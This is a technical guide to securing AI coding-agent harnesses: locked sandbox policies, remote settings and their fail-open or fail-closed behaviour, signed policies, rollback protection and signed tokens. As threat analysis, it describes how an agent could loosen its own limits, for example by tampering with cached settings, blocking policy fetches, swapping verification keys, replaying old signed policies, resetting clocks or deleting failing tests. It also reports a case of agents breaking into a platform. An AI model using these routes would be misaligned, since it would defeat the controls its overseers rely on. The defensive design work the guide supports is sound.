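| 9:00 | The launcher closes unneeded files, applies the kernel limits and checks that they are active | A, locked |
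| 9:01 | The agent starts and reads the library's release notes, its first untrusted text | A, locked |
| 9:25 | The database tests fail because the sandbox blocks the connection | A, locked |
| 9:28 | The agent finishes the other work, writes down what is missing and stops | A, locked |
| 9:40 | The developer reads the note and adds the database's address from a separate account | B, not yet in force |
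| 9:42 | The harness ends all remaining processes and starts a new session | B, locked |
| 9:43 | The agent runs the database tests | B, locked |

The check at 9:00 is easy to leave out, but without it a session can run without the locked policy ever being applied. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator has to turn on `failIfUnavailable` to make it stop instead. GitLab's platform also ran agents without a sandbox when it could not create one, with only a warning in the job log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail, though GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation where a project supplies its own container image or setup script.

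Ending the old processes at 9:42 matters more when the new policy is stricter. A background process from the first session keeps the limits it started with, so if policy B had removed access to the registry, that process could still download from it if left running.

The developer also has to decide what the new session inherits. If it resumes the old conversation, it keeps any injected instruction from the release notes, and a model following that instruction now has access to a database. Starting a fresh conversation with a short note from the developer is safer. A note from the agent is less safe because an attacker could have influenced it. The edited project files can also contain instructions, so a restart lets the developer review the work but doesn't by itself remove the attacker's influence.

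### Restarting or loosening a live session

With a live prompt, the developer could have approved the database at 9:25 and the agent would have carried on. The kernel's part of a restart is trivial, as Sandlock's 5 milliseconds show, but the agent loses its place in the task and may have to repeat a long build. But how much time a prompt saves depends on whether anyone is watching. In the example, 15 of the 17 minutes between the failure and the restart passed before the developer read the note, and a prompt would have gone unanswered for just as long.

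The live interface also adds another way to change the policy. It has to accept looser permissions while the agent is running, so the authority graph should include everything that can answer a prompt or imitate an answer. If changes require a restart, the developer has to edit the policy away from the agent, which at least makes it clear when a change is permanent.

Restarting seems the better default for broad or lasting permissions, and for any agent that reads untrusted text unattended. It is probably excessive for a developer who watches the agent and wants to allow one harmless domain. If sessions keep stopping for the same reason, the starting policy is wrong. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users who need a different boundary to change the defaults instead of relying on one-off exceptions.

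Some designs reduce the need for either. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a sandbox that gives each tool call its own file access, network access and stand-in credentials, which expire when the call finishes. The process's kernel limits stay fixed, and a permission that one call needs does not remain available to the next. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting a task into stages with different fixed limits. The stage that reads private data has no network access, and the stage with network access receives only what the first one passes on. That data can still carry a malicious instruction.

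A fixed policy can also contain rules that depend on what has already happened. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), AWS's Strands Box keeps a shared history of the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. A rule could block outgoing web requests once the agent has read customer data, or let the agent push code only after the tests pass.

The first of these rules can only tighten the policy, but the second gives the agent a new power when a condition is met, and the agent may control that condition. For example, an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by deleting the ones that fail. Before allowing such a rule, a designer should trace who can make its condition true, as for any other control. Strands Box also relies on more trusted code than a plain sandbox does, including interpreters for shell commands and Python. Marc Brooker, who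 wrote AWS's post on the design, acknowledges that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. The software is a developer preview and currently runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips.

### Where a fixed policy gives no protection

The kernel enforces the lock, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can remove it. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. An agent that runs a stranger's code all day on a laptop full of credentials is fairly close to that case.

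Locking the policy also doesn't prevent harm that the policy allows. In OpenAI's example of the altered code formatter, the agent can change the project's copy of Prettier because it is in node_modules, a folder the agent can write to. Git often ignores this folder, so the change might not appear when the developer lists modified files. If the editor runs Prettier at each save, saving any file runs the malicious code outside the sandbox. The agent has not touched .git or .codex, and the sandbox has enforced its policy correctly.

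OpenAI relies on the model's training to make such behaviour less likely, which is weaker than a limit the agent cannot cross. A designer could instead install dependencies before the session and make node_modules read-only. The agent could then no longer add packages itself, and some build tools would have to keep their temporary files elsewhere. Alternatively, the developer could have the editor run a copy of Prettier from outside the project.

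Fixing the policy for one session makes the start of the next session a more attractive target, because the agent may still be able to write to a file that the harness will read then. The harness should load policy only from locations the agent could not write to at any point during the previous session, and it should show the user any changes to the policy before applying them.

Persistent agents complicate this because their sessions may never end. A policy locked in March would still apply in June and still grant permissions for a project that finished in April. The operator can set a maximum session length, after which the agent restarts under the current policy. Under a tighten-only lock, the operator can also withdraw old permissions without waiting for the restart.

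## Remote settings and feature flags

To withdraw a permission from a running agent, an operator has to get the new rule onto the agent's machine. Doing this separately for 3,000 machines is slow, so several vendors let administrators write the policy once on a server, and each copy of the harness downloads it. Vendors also use feature flags, which are values that change a program's behaviour without a new release. The program often fetches these values from a server.

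The main advantage of remote settings is speed. If a researcher finds a hole in a sandbox at noon, an administrator can switch off the affected feature that afternoon, even on laptops whose owners put off updates. A central policy also saves the administrator from having to keep thousands of local files consistent.

A remotely set control depends on every step between the server and the enforcement point. Anyone who can edit the setting, intercept it, block its delivery or change the copy on the machine can change the control. An agent that can interfere with any of these steps may be able to loosen its own limits, so each step needs its own node in the authority graph.

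### From the console to a running session

An Owner of a company's account can forbid the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts by entering a rule in Anthropic's web console, which applies it to the company's users. An intruder with the Owner's login could remove the rule, and so could an agent working in a browser where the Owner is signed in. Ordinary mistakes are probably more common. Anthropic says the console checks the text for errors but lets the Owner save it despite a warning. In *What Are Feature Flag Best Practices for AI-Native Teams?*, Datadog, which sells monitoring and feature-flag software, recommends a separate approval for high-risk edits such as changing a global kill switch. Anthropic's audit log records the account and device behind each edit, which helps investigators afterwards but does not prevent a bad edit.

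Anthropic's servers then store the rule. An intruder on those servers could change the policies of many customers at once, and an outage would keep all of them from getting new rules.

Claude Code fetches the settings when it starts. An attacker on the network could try to substitute different settings, but blocking the connection is usually easier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code skips the fetch if an environment variable selects another model provider or a different server address. A session can also fetch the wrong organisation's settings. API keys from the Claude Console belong to a separate organisation, so an automated job that uses one does not receive the rules the company set in claude.ai. Both cases are easy to miss because nothing has broken. The command `claude doctor` shows whether the settings loaded and, if not, why.

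After a successful fetch, Claude Code saves a copy of the remote settings in the user's home folder so that it can apply them immediately next time. The agent's commands can edit this copy unless a sandbox prevents it. Anthropic says an edit lasts only until the next successful fetch. But Claude Code keeps using the saved copy when a fetch fails, so an edit could last much longer on a machine that cannot reach the server.

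An altered cached copy could also keep Claude Code from fetching the real settings. The settings can include proxy and server addresses, and if Claude Code applied an altered address at once, the next fetch might go to an attacker's server. Claude Code therefore does not apply these addresses until the real server has confirmed the settings.

Codex signs its cached copy to make tampering harder. The developer who added the cache, gt-oai, explains in *cloud requirements* (2026) that the signature is meant only to stop unsophisticated tampering, since a determined user could compile Codex without any of the checks. That limit is reasonable for a control on users, who own the machine, but a designer who wants to restrict the agent still has to find out whether the agent could replace the Codex program.

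Claude Code checks the server for updates every hour during a session. If a request fails, the session continues under the old rules, so the usual failure is a delay in applying updates.

Finally, the harness has to use the new value. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, but a few, such as a change of default model, take effect only at the next launch. A sandbox may read its settings only when it starts. In *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, a GitLab developer observed that the agent could overwrite the sandbox's settings file, although the edit would not affect a sandbox that was already running. GitLab now keeps the file in a folder where the sandbox blocks writes. A sandbox that reads its settings only at startup also won't apply an administrator's urgent restriction until it restarts.

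### When the settings do not arrive

When a control cannot load or start, it fails open if the program continues without it and fails closed if the program stops. The table compares how Codex and Claude Code start when they cannot reach the settings server. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's documentation from June 2026. Administrators can turn on the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting in Claude Code.

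| Copy on the machine | Codex | Claude Code by default | Claude Code with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Uses the copy | Uses the copy | Exits |
| Out of date | Starts without the cloud settings | Uses the copy | Exits |
| None | Starts without the cloud settings | Starts without the server's settings | Exits |

When either program starts without the server's settings, it still applies any policy an administrator has installed on the machine. But when Claude Code uses its cached copy of those settings, they replace most of the local policy by default, just as fresh server settings would. An agent with no connection usually cannot reach its model either, so the dangerous case is a partial failure, in which the request for settings fails but requests to the model succeed.

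The middle row shows how an expiry time can remove a restriction. OpenAI gave Codex's cached copy of the policy an expiry time, originally one hour, which prevents an old policy from staying in force indefinitely. But if Codex cannot get a new copy and fails open, the old restriction lapses and nothing replaces it. Keeping the old copy would be safer here, unless the company had tightened the policy since.

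OpenAI's documentation calls the arrangement "best-effort", and Codex retries the fetch before giving up. The program may also be stricter than the documentation. Codex's public change history, *Commit graph* (2026), includes a change by alexsong-oai on 27 February 2026 that made the cloud settings fail closed, at first only in the command-line program. The documentation still described fail-open behaviour in June, perhaps because it was out of date or because it described versions of Codex that the change did not cover. An administrator can check by blocking the settings service on a test machine with no cached copy and seeing whether Codex starts. Limits that matter should also be in the machine's own system file, which Codex still applies when the cloud settings are missing.

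By default, Claude Code can briefly run without its restrictions even when the network works. If it starts without a cached copy of the settings, it opens the session immediately and applies the restrictions when they arrive. The exception is when a developer signs in as the program starts. It then waits up to five seconds for the settings before opening the session.

With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` on, Claude Code waits for fresh settings before starting and exits if it cannot get them. The server can deliver this setting, and Claude Code then saves it for later starts. A new machine has no saved copy, so the administrator also has to install the setting locally to cover the first launch. Even then, sessions that skip the fetch, including those that use another model provider, start without waiting.

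Anthropic has since moved partly towards failing closed. For some company logins, it can block a session from starting unless the developer has the organisation's settings or a recent cached copy. The hourly update still fails open, because stopping every running session after one lost request would be a severe response.

On GitLab's agent platform, by contrast, settings could arrive correctly and still have no effect. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the sandbox needed Anthropic's sandbox package in the job's container image, and that the job had to be able to create the isolated Linux environment the package uses. If either was missing, the job ran without a sandbox, and GitLab warns that it could still "run fine." The administrator's list of permitted domains then had no effect, because only the sandbox enforced it, and the agent could reach any address that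 the job's machine could reach.

GitLab still runs jobs this way by default, but since version 19.6 an administrator can make them fail instead. Projects cannot turn this setting off in their configuration files. But the check only looks for a command with the sandbox's name, and a project that supplies its own container image decides which program has that name. For unsandboxed jobs, GitLab suggests restricting network traffic outside the job, for example with a firewall on the host. This would also help with custom images, since the project does not control the firewall.

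GitLab chose the opposite default for its rules about which tools an agent may use. According to GitLab, the agent receives no tools if the service that looks up those rules keeps failing. Losing a tool stops the agent from working, as would a missing sandbox if the administrator required one. The defaults therefore probably differ more because of how the two features developed than because of any difference in risk.

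### Why kill-switch advice gives the wrong fallback

Teams that already use feature flags may handle safety settings the same way. A kill switch is a flag that leaves a feature on until someone turns it off, for example because a payment service is failing. The program also needs a fallback value for when it cannot get the flag. Datadog's *Kill Switches* recommends a fallback of true, so that a connection problem does not turn the feature off. This is sensible for an online shop, which loses sales when its checkout page is down.

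Suppose the flag is called `allow_unsandboxed_commands` and a container uses a fallback of true when it cannot reach the flag service. Any connection problem would then let the agent run commands outside the sandbox. The fallback can also undo the kill switch, because if an administrator sets the flag to false during an attack, a new container that cannot reach the service would still start with true. An agent that could block the connection could cause this deliberately.

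Flag systems make missing values uncommon. Datadog describes a design in which each program caches the flags and checks them locally, and a network of other servers keeps copies in case the main ones go down. This keeps the application running, but a program that has cached a value of true will keep using it until its next refresh, even if someone turns the flag off.

A safety flag should fall back to whichever value permits less. For example, `sandbox_enabled` should fall back to true and `allow_unsandboxed_commands` to false. According to Anthropic, Claude Code follows this rule for most sandbox settings, treating an unreadable value as true if the setting turns the sandbox on and as false if the setting loosens it. If Claude Code cannot read an entry in the list of blocked domains, it also withholds the administrator's list of allowed domains until someone fixes the error.

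Some settings have no obviously safe value. Claude Code ignores an unreadable value for `disableAllHooks`, because turning off all hooks would also turn off any that the administrator uses to check the agent. It also ignores an unreadable value for `failIfUnavailable`, which stops Claude Code when the sandbox cannot start. Anthropic made this exception so that one typo could not stop sessions across a company. An administrator who depends on `failIfUnavailable` should therefore confirm after each edit that it loaded.

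Designers also have to decide what happens when a value was never set. GitLab's tool rules fail closed after an error, but if nobody has written a rule for a tool, the agent is always allowed to use it. A new tool is therefore permitted by default, even at a company that has restricted all the earlier ones.

Privacy settings can unexpectedly make a program fall back on its built-in defaults. In Claude Code, turning off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic, also stops the program from fetching feature flags. If a safety control depended on a flag, everyone who had turned off telemetry would get the flag's default value, so that value has to be safe.

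### Counting the cost of each choice

The following numbers are invented. A company starts 2,000 agent sessions a day in new containers, which have no cached settings, and 1% of settings fetches fail:

2,000 × 0.01 = 20

Each day, 20 sessions run without the company's restrictions if the harness fails open, or do not start if it fails closed.

The two groups of 20 have very different consequences. A developer whose session does not start notices and tries again, and if failures are independent, a single retry reduces the expected number of blocked starts to

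2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2

which is one every five days. The 20 unrestricted sessions look normal, so nobody retries them. Most will do no harm, because most agents do nothing that the restrictions would have blocked. But over 250 working days they add up to 5,000 sessions in which the agent had only whatever local limits remained.

Real failures often happen at the same time. If the company's starts are spread over ten hours and the settings server is down for one of them, about 200 starts fail, and retrying does not help until the server recovers. Failing closed is then disruptive, especially for automated jobs that other work depends on. The average failure rate is also a poor guide to attacks, because if a hostile program can block the fetch on one machine, the failure rate on that machine is 100%.

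For a company in this position, failing closed with automatic retries seems the better default. A third option is to start the session under a strict local policy, perhaps one that lets the agent read the project but not write files or use the network. The developer can then do some work during the outage, and the agent can't gain permissions by blocking the server.

Polling adds a separate cost when a restriction is urgent. Suppose 600 of the company's sessions are running at 10:00, when an administrator discovers that agents are leaking data to a particular domain and blocks it. If each session asks for updates once an hour, and their requests are spread evenly, the average session gets the new rule after 30 minutes and the last one just before 11:00. Together they run for

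600 × 0.5 = 300 session-hours

under the old policy. If 1% of requests fail, six sessions miss the change and keep the old policy for another hour.

Emergency controls can take up to about an hour to take effect in practice. Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user operate a session from another device. When an Owner turns it off for the organisation, connected sessions disconnect at their next policy refresh, which happens about once an hour. Anthropic notes that this works only in version 2.1.286 or later. More frequent polling shortens the delay but sends more requests to the server, and it does not help if someone is blocking those requests.

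An administrator who cannot wait for a remote setting to arrive should first act at the service the agent is using. If the code host disables the agent's account, it can refuse the agent's next request, whatever policy is on the laptop. A company firewall can also block the domain involved in the leak for every machine behind it.

### Letting remote settings only tighten

A designer can reduce the damage from a bad remote value by setting a minimum level of restriction locally. The server can then tighten the policy but never loosen it past that level.

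Let L be the set of actions that the local minimum allows and R the set that the remote policy allows. When the remote policy arrives, the agent may take only the actions in both sets:

A = L ∩ R

When it does not arrive, the harness uses an offline default D, which must be at least as strict as the local minimum:

A = D, where D ⊆ L

Either way, A ⊆ L. If L allows writing to the project and downloading from two package registries, an intruder who takes over the settings server cannot give the agent access to the user's home folder. The intruder can still remove permissions and stop people from working, but removed permissions are much easier to notice than added ones. If D allows no network access, an agent that blocks the settings server before a session starts also loses access to the registries.

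The rule does not help when an attacker blocks an urgent restriction during a session, because the agent keeps whatever the previous remote policy allowed. A designer can limit this by giving risky permissions an expiry time, after which the harness returns to D unless the server has renewed them. Claude Code partly does this for the tool servers that an organisation provides. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies cached restrictions immediately, but connects to those servers only after a fresh fetch has confirmed them. It waits up to 30 seconds, and if the fetch fails, the session starts without them.

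Current products apply the one-way rule unevenly. In GitLab's strict mode, a project can add to the administrator's blocked domains, but GitLab ignores any domains the project tries to allow. In its flexible mode, a project can add to both the blocked and allowed lists. Claude Code lets a file on the machine turn on certain sandbox restrictions regardless of what the server sends. For most other settings, both Claude Code and Codex by default let the server's value override a stricter local one, so an administrator cannot assume that a strict local file will still apply when the remote policy is looser.

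The strongest objection to the one-way rule is that fixing a bad minimum requires a new release. Suppose a vendor hard-codes a sandbox rule in the harness, and an operating-system update makes that rule block every build. The vendor could relax the rule in minutes with an ordinary flag, but under the one-way rule it has to write, test and publish a new version, and customers who test each version themselves might wait weeks. Some would probably turn the sandbox off in the meantime, which would be worse than a temporary remote exception.

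GitLab faced this kind of pressure in June 2026. Its incident report, *2026-06-03* (2026), describes how a change to the agent's default configuration conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy and stopped workflows from starting when the sandbox was on. Projects with custom agent setups kept working. For the affected projects, turning off the sandbox remotely would have been a tempting quick fix.

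The objection is a good reason to keep the minimum small. It should contain rules that almost never need to change, such as the one that stops the agent from editing its own policy. A list of permitted package registries changes too often to belong there. It also helps to keep the minimum in a protected file on the machine instead of in the program. The company's administrator can then correct it with the tools that manage the laptops, without waiting for the vendor. Someone who has taken over only the settings server still cannot change it.

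Some outages will still last longer under the one-way rule. That seems acceptable for agents with access to credentials or production systems, because an attacker who can loosen policy remotely can affect every machine within an hour. The rule may be excessive for an agent that works in a disposable container with nothing valuable inside.

### The vendor's emergency stop

A vendor that can change settings remotely can protect people who never hear about a flaw. It sees reports from many customers, so it may recognise an attack before any one of them does. Many customers also run old versions, either because nobody updates them or because the company has approved only one version. If the vendor can turn off a dangerous feature in those versions, it can limit the damage while people install the fix.

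Remote feature flags give the vendor little new authority over people who accept automatic updates, since it could already change the program by publishing a new version. They matter more to companies that keep every machine on a tested version. A flag can change how that version behaves after a company has approved it, so the test results may no longer apply to the program developers are running. These companies should ask the vendor which safety controls depend on flags, what the fallbacks are, and whether customers can lock the flags' values. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators pin Codex's feature flags through managed settings.

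Central delivery also creates a single point of failure. If a company makes Claude Code fail closed and `api.anthropic.com` becomes unreachable, nobody at the company can start a session. A fault at the vendor can have the same effect on every customer who relies on its defaults, as the GitLab incident did for projects without a custom setup. A company can reduce the disruption by keeping a second tool for urgent work, as long as that tool's limits are just as strict. Otherwise people will switch to the less restricted tool whenever the main one stops.

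The damage would be worse if an intruder took over the channel. Claude Code's server settings can include hooks, which run commands on developers' machines, so anyone who controls the settings can potentially control those machines. Claude Code therefore warns the user before it applies new hooks or certain changes that weaken the sandbox, and it exits if the user refuses them. This is a form of separation of privilege, because both the administrator and the user have to agree.

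Unattended agents don't get this protection. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, as in an automated job, it cannot show the warning, so it applies the new settings for that run without approval. Nobody is watching the agent in these sessions either. A company that runs such jobs can compensate by requiring a second administrator to approve changes before anyone enters them in the console.

Remote changes can also be hard to trace on the machine. Claude Code can run a hook that logs edits to local settings files, but it does not run that hook when server settings arrive or change. An investigator who looked only at the machine's log could wrongly conclude that the policy had not changed. The server's audit log contains the remote changes, but to connect the two logs, each machine would need to record which version of the settings it applied and when.

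Anthropic describes its server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that on an unmanaged device a user can bypass them without administrator rights. An agent running as that user may be able to do the same. Anthropic recommends installing the settings through device-management software for stronger enforcement, since this can protect them from changes by the user's account. Companies whose developers also use Anthropic's cloud sessions need both methods, because those sessions do not read the settings installed on the laptop.

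The vendor's emergency power should be limited to disabling features and tightening restrictions. A vendor that finds a serious flaw could then disable the affected feature without asking anyone, but would need the customer's administrator to agree before restoring it or loosening any other restriction. The vendor could still stop customers' work by mistake, but customers would not have to trust it, or anyone who broke into its servers, with the power to remove their agents' limits.

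## Signing policy and checking it

A company that sends policy through servers it does not fully trust can sign the policy first. Each machine then checks the signature before applying the policy, so an intruder who controls only the server cannot write a new policy that the machines will accept. A signature alone does not prevent the intruder from withholding a policy or sending an old one.

### What a signature proves

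A digital signature uses a pair of keys, long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash, a short value that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. If somebody edits the file, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid new signature without the private key.

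The signature check takes the public key, the policy file's bytes and the signature. If the check passes, somebody with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. This is good evidence of who approved the policy, provided that only the people entitled to approve policy can use the private key.

A policy with a valid signature can still be wrong, out of date or not in use. An administrator may mistype a rule and then sign the file. A signature from March still matches the March file in October, when the policy may be out of date. The harness may also be running different rules, perhaps because it loaded them before the signed file arrived.

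Signing can protect a policy even from someone with administrator rights on the machine. App Control for Business is a Windows feature that restricts which programs can run. According to Microsoft, changing a signed App Control policy takes both administrator rights and access to the organisation's signing process. This is an example of the two keys that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering* explains that if malware running as an administrator alters the policy anyway, Windows fails to start. This protection requires Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the software that starts the machine.

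### The checking procedure

The policy's version number and expiry date are inside the file, so they mean nothing until the signature has passed. The program that loads the policy should work in this order:

1. Get the public key from a place that the agent cannot write to, such as a system folder that only an administrator can change. The key must not arrive with the policy, because anyone who forged the policy could send a matching key.
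2. Read the policy file into memory once, and verify the signature over exactly those bytes.
3. Check that the policy is meant for this machine. The signed text should name the company, the product and the group of machines. Otherwise somebody could copy a loose policy for disposable test servers onto a laptop, where its signature would still be valid.
4. Compare the version number with the lowest version that the machine may accept.
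5. Compare the expiry date with a clock that the agent cannot set.
6. If any check fails, refuse the whole file and report the failure. Keep the last verified policy if it is still in date, and otherwise use the strict offline default.
7. Load the rules from the copy in memory, and record the new version number as the minimum.

The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, uses similar checks. Its client programs ship with trusted keys, and an application cannot access a downloaded file until the checks are complete. The specification also requires that clients be able to try again after a failed update. Without that rule, an attacker could permanently disable a harness by sending it one corrupt file.

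### Ways the check can fail

Signing the policy doesn't protect it if the agent can use the signing key. In the worked inventory, a CI job published settings to every laptop, and the agent could edit the script that the job ran. Even if the laptops had accepted only settings signed by the company, the agent could have obtained a valid signature for any policy if the job had the key so that it could sign and publish in one step. A hardware device that never reveals the key would not have helped much, because the job could still have used the device to sign. OpenAI accepts this weakness in Codex's signed cache, since it compiles the key into the program on the user's machine, as gt-oai explains.

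An agent that cannot sign a policy may still be able to defeat the signature check by replacing the public key with one of its own, or the verifier with a program that accepts everything. The public key, the verifier and any setting that specifies the key's location are therefore controls and belong in the authority graph. App Control is unusually strong here because the Windows kernel enforces the policy from early in startup. A harness in a developer's home folder lacks this protection, so a signature check inside it may stop tampering on the network but will not stop tampering by the agent.

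A harness can also verify one policy file and load another. If it checks the file on disk and then reopens it to read the rules, a background process can replace the file in between. Reading the file only once prevents this for the policy itself, but policies often refer to other files. For example, Codex's managed requirements can name hook scripts, which OpenAI tells administrators to deliver separately. A signature on the requirements would cover a script's path but not its contents. To protect the contents, the signed policy can include each script's hash, which the harness checks against the script before running it.

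Signing also achieves little if the harness accepts unsigned policy by another route. Companies often introduce signing gradually, let old unsigned files keep working, and then forget to end the exception. In Microsoft's App Control, administrators have to remove the option that permits unsigned policies, and if they sign a main policy, they must also sign every policy that supplements it. For a coding agent, the forgotten route might be an environment variable or a project settings file that the harness reads without checking it.

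### Restoring an old policy

Suppose that on 1 June a company signs version 7 of its policy, which lets the agent reach any web address. After a leak, on 20 June, an administrator signs version 12, which permits only two package registries. Each policy expires 30 days after signing. The agent then performs a rollback by finding a copy of version 7 in a backup and putting it where the harness expects version 12.

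The signature does not stop it. Nobody has altered version 7, and signing version 12 did nothing to the earlier signature, so

V(k, m₇, s₇) = V(k, m₁₂, s₁₂) = 1

The harness needs two more conditions. Let v be the version number in the policy, e its expiry date, t the current time and v_min the minimum version stored on the machine. The harness accepts the policy only if

V(k, m, s) = 1, v ≥ v_min and t < e

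After loading a policy, it sets v_min to that policy's version. The table gives the result of offering version 7 to different laptops.

| Date and laptop | Signature only | Signature and minimum version | Signature and expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June, has loaded version 12 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 25 June, has never received version 12 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 July, has never received version 12 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

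The laptop in the middle row cannot detect that version 12 exists. An attacker who blocks its updates can keep it on version 7 until 1 July, which The Update Framework calls a freeze attack. A shorter lifetime reduces the delay, but a person or an automated system then has to sign more often.

The stored minimum needs the same protection as the policy. If the agent can delete it, the harness may treat the laptop as new and accept version 7. A new machine has no stored minimum, so its installer should supply one. Restoring a virtual machine from an old snapshot also restores the old minimum, and then only the expiry date prevents a rollback. Agents that start in a fresh container each time have the same problem, because their minimum is only as recent as the container image.

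The expiry check depends on the clock. An agent that can set the clock back can make an expired policy pass the check, and a clock that is wrong by accident can make the harness refuse a valid policy. The Update Framework lists incorrect clocks as an open problem.

Administrators sometimes need to bring back old rules, for example when version 12 breaks every build. They can sign the version 7 rules again as version 13, which records the decision and requires no exception to the version check. Each signed change should have its own version number. App Control accepts an update whose version equals the current one, so two different policies with the same number could replace each other.

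### Several keys instead of one

Short expiry dates conflict with safe key storage. A policy that expires every day needs a new signature every day. In practice, this means leaving a key on an automated server, although keys are safest offline. Under The Update Framework, designers should not assume that private keys will stay secret. The framework grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It does not interpret the files it distributes, so a company can use it for policy as well as software.

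Its main idea is to divide the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that every role may use | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file, here each policy | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list, so that nobody can mix parts of different releases | Offline |
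| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | On a server that signs automatically |

The key on the server is the easiest to steal, but it cannot approve a policy. The company can therefore renew the timestamp every day without exposing the key that approves policy. A thief with the server key could keep presenting an old snapshot as the latest, which would hold machines at the old policy until the snapshot expired.

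Each role can also require signatures from several keys. If a role has n keys and needs k signatures, it withstands the theft of k − 1 keys and the loss of n − k. A role that needs two signatures from three keys can withstand one theft or one loss. Requiring all three would protect against two thefts, but losing any key would stop the role from signing. The verifier has to count each key only once, however many signatures it made. The calculation assumes that a thief has to steal the keys separately. If one administrator keeps two of the three keys on the same laptop, a thief who breaks into it can sign for a two-signature role.

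Keys also need replacing. A new root list must have enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list needs signatures from two old keys and three new ones. A laptop that has been offline for a year downloads each list it missed, in order, and checks it against the one before. If thieves get enough root keys to sign a list, The Update Framework advises the company to assume that the thieves have taken over its machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

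Someone who briefly controls a signing key could sign a file with an enormous version number, and machines that accepted it would then reject every genuine update as a rollback. In The Update Framework, replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys makes clients delete their stored copies of those roles' files, which also removes the inflated version numbers. A simpler system that stores a single minimum version number needs an equivalent, such as a command that lets an administrator reset the number from outside the agent's account.

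*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular re-signing the framework's most controversial part and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow. The threat does seem narrow for ordinary software updates, where an attacker has to get between the user and the server. But a coding agent already runs on the machine that receives the policy and may be able to block the connection itself, so freezing is a more realistic threat for agents.

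### Signed permission tokens

Many services put permissions in a signed token that the caller presents with each request. A token might state that its holder can read one repository until 3 p.m. The service can then act on the token without looking up the caller. But GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that if the service does not verify the signature, the caller can claim any permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a package service accepted a token's claim to administrator permissions even though its signature was invalid, in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

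Most of the procedure for policy files also applies to tokens. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes common mistakes with one widely used format. Each token in this format names the algorithm that supposedly protects it, so whoever presents the token can influence how the service checks it. Some libraries accepted tokens that were marked as unsigned. Others tried to block such tokens with a list of banned algorithm names but missed variant spellings.

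The draft requires the service to decide in advance which algorithms it accepts and to use each key with only one of them. If any cryptographic check fails, the service must reject the whole token. Libraries must not accept unsigned tokens unless the calling program explicitly allows them.

Sheffer and colleagues also warn that one service might accept a valid token issued for another. For example, a token for an issue tracker might work at a code host that trusts the same issuer. Each service should therefore check that the token names it as the recipient and that the issuer created the token for this purpose. The rule about exact bytes also matters because some programs could verify a token in one format and then read its permissions in another, which let an attacker attach forged permissions to a valid signature.

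Rollback is harder to prevent with tokens. A service may issue thousands of them with different permissions, so one minimum version is of little use. Suppose an agent receives a broad token at 9:55 and an administrator narrows its permissions at 10:00. The token's signature is still valid, so the agent keeps the old permissions until the token expires. That is 10:10 if tokens last 15 minutes, but weeks later if they last a month. For dangerous actions, the service can check with a central server that the token is still good, but this loses much of the convenience of signed tokens.

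### What signing costs

Somebody has to look after the private keys and be available to use them. If every policy change needs two administrators, finding both at 11 p.m. on a Saturday could take hours. That is too long to wait to block a domain during a leak, although loosening a policy can usually wait until Monday.

A company can keep a separate emergency key for adding restrictions. The Update Framework allows the targets role to trust another key for certain files only. One of these files could list extra prohibitions and be signed by a single on-call administrator. The harness would subtract these prohibitions from what the main policy allows. It should keep each prohibition until the main policy's signers remove it. Otherwise, someone who stole the emergency key could cancel earlier restrictions by signing an empty list.

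If a company loses access to the only signing key its machines accept, it cannot change its policy, and every harness falls back to its offline default when the current policy expires. App Control is an example of the work recovery can involve. According to Microsoft's *Remove App Control for Business policies*, removing a signed main policy requires a replacement of the same or a higher version, signed with a certificate that the original policy lists.

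Without that certificate, somebody has to turn off Secure Boot in the machine's firmware, start Windows with its code checks suspended and delete the policy. They may also need the disk encryption recovery key. At 20 minutes per machine, 3,000 laptops would take 1,000 hours. The work usually requires a person at the keyboard, which makes it hard for an agent to remove the policy this way. Microsoft advises administrators to deploy an unsigned version first to find mistakes, and to restart test machines at least twice after signing.

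Strict rollback protection can be just as hard to undo. Microsoft offers a block on older Windows components that administrators can lock into a machine's firmware. Reformatting the disk does not remove the lock, and a machine restored to an earlier state will not start while Secure Boot is on. This is probably excessive for an agent's policy. It is usually strict enough to set a minimum version in a protected file that an administrator can correct.

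Many companies can get the same protection more simply by having device-management software install the policy in a file that only root, the system's administrator account, can change, and running the agent as an ordinary user. A signature then adds little on that machine, because the verifier and its public key would depend on the same file permissions as the policy. Codex's system-wide requirements file on Linux and Macs can work this way. Signing is more useful when policy passes through caches, mirrors or build jobs that the company trusts less than its signers. It also helps when the agent might gain administrator rights, but only if the check depends on something an administrator cannot change, such as the firmware.

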